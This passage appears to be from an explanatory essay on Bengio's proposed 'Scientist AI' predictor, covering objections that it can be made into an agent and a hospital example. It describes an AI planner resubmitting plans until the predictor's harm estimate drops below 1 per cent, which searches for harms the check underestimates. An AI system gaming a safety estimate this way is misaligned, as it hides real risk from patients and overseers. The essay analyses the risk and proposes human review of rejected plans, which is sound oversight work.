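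Other objections concern how people would use the predictor. The same commenter pointed out that an AI trained only to classify chess moves by quality becomes a player as soon as someone makes the moves it rates highest. Bengio's team acknowledges that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the results of each action. The paper relies on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this.

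Another participant replied that a predictor is less dangerous than an agent even if someone acts on its answers because, like an honest oracle, it gives answers because they are true, not because of their effects. This is right about the predictor, but the hospital would use it with a planner. If the planner is allowed to revise and resubmit a plan until the estimate falls below 1 per cent, the two programs together search for plans whose harm the predictor underestimates.

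The Scientist AI is a research plan, so nobody knows how well it would predict the behaviour of ten ward managers. If the hospital had one, staff could ask it for a single estimate per plan, and a person could read every rejected plan before the planner writes another. The board would learn more about the planner from several rejections in a row for the same reason than from the plan that finally passed.
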